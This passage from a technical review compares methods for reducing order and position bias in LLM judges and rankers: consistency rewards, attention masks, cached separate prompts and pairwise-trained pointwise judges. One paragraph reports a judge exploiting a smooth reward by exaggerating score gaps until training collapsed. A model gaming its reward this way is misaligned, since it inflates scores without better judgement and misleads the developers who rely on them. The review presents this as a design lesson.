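| Pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

On PPE, training on both orders made no difference until a joint reward linked them. That reward cut the flip rate by 8 points but didn't improve accuracy, which averaged 58.8% over the two orders without it and 58.3% with it. Some of the verdicts that stopped flipping became consistently right, and others evidently became consistently wrong.

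The gain on JudgeBench amounts to about six pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. The judge's bias towards one position also seems to have reversed there rather than disappeared. Without the joint reward, its accuracy was 63.1% in the benchmark's original order and 51.4% with the answers swapped. With the reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. A 70-billion-parameter version trained on both orders without the reward flipped 21.9% of its verdicts on PPE and 20.6% on JudgeBench, so model size made at least as much difference as the reward.

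Jia and colleagues rewarded the Writing-Zero judge for each correct verdict separately, but they too included every pair in both orders. They first fine-tuned the judge on 1,000 examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the earlier answer about 60% of the time. They used only pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, to keep this bias out of the data. But the fine-tuned judge at first favoured the later answer. During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the earlier answer rose towards 50%.

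That share still fluctuated from one training batch to the next, so Jia and colleagues weighted the correct verdicts. If 60 of the 100 verdicts in a batch favour the later answer, a correct verdict for an earlier answer counts 1.2 times as much as usual (60/50), and one for a later answer counts 0.8 times as much (40/50). The weighting visibly reduced the fluctuation.

An even split between the slots doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable, and the same was true of the film rankings that Bito and colleagues studied. Jia and colleagues report the overall split but not how often swapping two answers changes the verdict.

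In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce position bias, but they don't report a flip rate either. They trained their judge on examples that varied the answers' order, length and formatting, teaching it to prefer sound verdicts over biased ones. They then used reinforcement learning to make its pairwise and pointwise verdicts consistent. The reward for a pairwise verdict depends on whether it agrees with reference scores for the two answers. Training therefore pushes both formats towards the same labels without comparing the judge's verdicts with each other.

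FairJudge's pairwise and pointwise verdicts agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from. This agreement rate provides very little evidence about order effects. Perfect agreement would rule them out, because pointwise scores don't depend on order, but with 65.5% agreement in each order, up to 69% of pairwise verdicts could still flip when the order is swapped.

### Masks that keep candidates apart

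Training can only discourage a model from using information about order. An attention mask can withhold some of that information by controlling which parts of the text the model may use when it processes each word. Without such a mask, a candidate's score depends on the shared instructions $H$, the candidate's own text $c_i$, the candidates before it $c_{<i}$ and its position $p_i$:

$$s_i = f(H, c_i, c_{<i}, p_i)$$

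Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, describe InvariRank, a recommendation model that removes the last two. Its mask lets the words of a candidate draw on the shared instructions and on one another, but not on other candidates. The model also numbers every candidate's words from the same starting point, as if each candidate came first. The score becomes

$$s_i = g(H, c_i)$$

so neither the order of the candidates nor the choice of neighbours can affect it. The computer still scores all the candidates in one pass. The score itself is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of the candidate's description, so the model doesn't write a list of verdicts.

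The team tested the design on lists of 25 films or books. With Llama-3.2-3B, rankings from two random orders of the same films disagreed on 0.6% of pairs, compared with 5.7% after similar fine-tuning without the mask and shared numbering. For books, the figures were 0.8% and 11.2%. In theory the design should eliminate disagreement, and what remains probably comes from rounding in the arithmetic.

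Ranking quality fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.817 for films and from 0.411 to 0.387 for books. With Mistral-7B, it fell by 0.018 for films and 0.046 for books. Bito, Ren and He acknowledge that separating the candidates may discard useful comparisons. The loss could be larger for answers to the same question, because a judge can use one solution to find an error in another but learns little about one film's merits from another film.

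Most of the improvement in consistency comes from the mask. With the mask but no shared numbering, the film rankings disagreed on about 4% of pairs. With the numbering but no mask, they disagreed on 23% and their quality fell sharply. That is understandable, since the words of all 25 films had overlapping position numbers and could still influence one another.

A judge that writes out its verdicts needs a stricter mask. Xie and Alanwar point out that each verdict, like each candidate, must draw only on the shared instructions and its own item. The item's label and position number also must not depend on its place in the batch. If the judge reads the candidates separately but then writes one explanation for all of them, the neighbours can affect the scores again.

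*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) uses a mask to stop the options in a multiple-choice question from drawing on each other, and it starts every option from the same position number. It deliberately lets the text after the options draw on all of them, so the model can compare them before it answers. The order of the options can't affect this comparison, but which options are present still can.

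The change did not reduce accuracy in most tests. On a set of difficult science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B was right 56.3% of the time on average over all orders of the options, but answered only 26.9% of the questions correctly in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 65.0% on both measures. Across five models and four question sets, one run of Set-LLM beat a majority vote of the ordinary model's answers over many option orders in 16 of 20 cases.

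Exact invariance required 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the lower-precision arithmetic developers often use. With lower precision, reordering the options changes the order of some additions, and the rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer propose the design for LLM judges but tested it only on multiple-choice questions, so we don't know how well it would compare long answers or score each one.

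| Design | Order effects | Membership effects | Can the judge compare answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-consistency fine-tuning | Reduced | Possibly reduced | Yes |
| Reward for consistent pairwise verdicts | Reduced | Not targeted | Yes |
| Set-LLM | Removed | Can remain | Yes, after it has read each one separately |
| InvariRank | Removed | Removed | No |
| One answer per prompt | Removed | Removed | No |

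Masks and new position numbers require access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a commercial provider's judge can't add them. The developer can still put each answer in its own prompt.

### One answer per prompt with a cached prefix

Even with the discount for cached instructions, separate prompts can cost more than a batch. Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the input cost per item. Let $S$ be the length of the shared text, $L$ the length of an item, $k$ the number of items in a batch, and $c$ the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price. The costs are

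$$\text{separate prompts, cached: } cS + L \qquad \text{batch, not cached: } \frac{S}{k} + L$$

If the batch uses the cache too, its cost falls to $cS/k + L$. The formulas leave out the judge's output and the one-time cost of storing the shared text.

Suppose a platform moderates 60-token comments with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. With a separate prompt for each comment, the cost per comment is equivalent to 2,060 full-price tokens without caching and 200 + 60 = 260 with it. In batches of 25, the cost per comment is 80 + 60 = 140 without caching and 8 + 60 = 68 with it. Cached separate prompts are therefore nearly twice as expensive as uncached batches and nearly four times as expensive as cached ones.

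For long answers, the relative difference is much smaller. If each item has 1,500 tokens, cached separate prompts cost 1,700 tokens per item and uncached batches cost 1,580. The difference is still 120 tokens, but separate prompts now cost only 8% more. A developer who runs the judge on their own machines can reuse the shared text with almost no extra computation. This brings $c$ close to zero, so separate prompts take about as much computation as cached batches.

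To get the full benefit of the cache, Xie and Alanwar would have to rearrange their prompts, which put the request for a verdict after the items.

Whether separate prompts lose accuracy depends on the task. In search, Frohmann and colleagues found no clear difference between a model trained and used on one passage at a time (0.466) and their order-consistent model reading 20 at a time (0.459). In finding passages that support an answer, the order-consistent model scored 0.043 higher with ten passages in a prompt than with one. The questions in that task require facts from more than one passage, and it can be hard to see why one passage matters without reading another.

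In the J1 tests, pointwise judging removed the order effect completely, with little loss of accuracy compared with pairwise judging. The pointwise judge's initial scores look much higher because a pairwise judge counts as correct only if it is right in both orders. A fairer comparison breaks the pointwise judge's ties at random and averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders. On PPE, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge then scores 58.5%, and the best pairwise judges score between 58% and 59%. With 70 billion parameters, pointwise judging scores about 72% and pairwise about 73%.

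### Comparing answers only during training

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their pointwise judge on pairs, by rewarding it when its separate scores put the better answer first. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, developed this idea further to keep the fine distinctions of pairwise judging at the cost of pointwise scoring. For each training pair, their judge writes four critiques with scores for the better answer and four for the worse one, and it never sees both answers together. A score for the better answer earns a reward of +1 if it satisfies

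$$s > \bar{s}_{\text{worse}} + \delta$$

and −1 otherwise. A score for the worse answer earns +1 if it is below the better answer's average by more than $\delta$. The margin $\delta$ is 0 when the human annotators called one answer better and 1 when they called it much better.

Suppose the better answer gets scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6, which average 7.5, and the worse one gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, which average 6.5. With no margin, a score for the better answer has to exceed 6.5, so the 9, 8 and 7 get a reward of +1 and the 6 gets −1. With a margin of 1, a score has to exceed 6.5 + 1 = 7.5, so only the 9 and the 8 get +1. GRPO then compares the four rewards for each answer and makes the critiques that led to the successful scores more likely.

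Song and colleagues first tried a smoother reward that kept increasing as the gap between the two answers' scores widened, but training collapsed. They explain that the judge could keep earning more reward by exaggerating the gap even after it had the order right, and that GRPO's normalisation reinforced this and drove the scores to extremes. The simple +1 and −1 rewards stop increasing once a score passes the threshold.

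With the same 32-billion-parameter model and the same 21,000 pairs, the method averaged 77.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for a standard reward model. The pairwise judge led the method by 4.7 points on RM-Bench but trailed it by 3.5 on JudgeBench.

Ties remain a weakness of scoring answers separately. With one score per answer, the judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two scores per answer cut ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut them to 0.47%. Across four benchmarks, averaging eight scores instead of one also raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%. Repeated scoring therefore provides some of the fine distinctions between answers. It takes more computation, but other answers still can't influence the scores.

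Song and colleagues also used the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one score per answer and to 56.6% with four. With one score, the model beat one trained with RRM-32B, a larger version of the pairwise judge that varied most between fixed orders. With four, it also beat one trained with RM-R1-32B, another pairwise judge. For a group of eight answers, the new judge needed 8 evaluations per question, while RRM needed 32 comparisons. The judges had different training data, so the experiment can't show that removing the neighbours caused the improvement.

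Pointwise judges can also learn from labels that another judge produced by reading candidates together. Frohmann and colleagues trained a model on one passage at a time and found that such labels raised its search quality by 0.029 compared with labels from separate scoring. But training can't give the judge information that appears only in a neighbouring answer, which may be why the pointwise translation judge trained on joint-scoring labels fell so far behind GRRM on idioms and slang.
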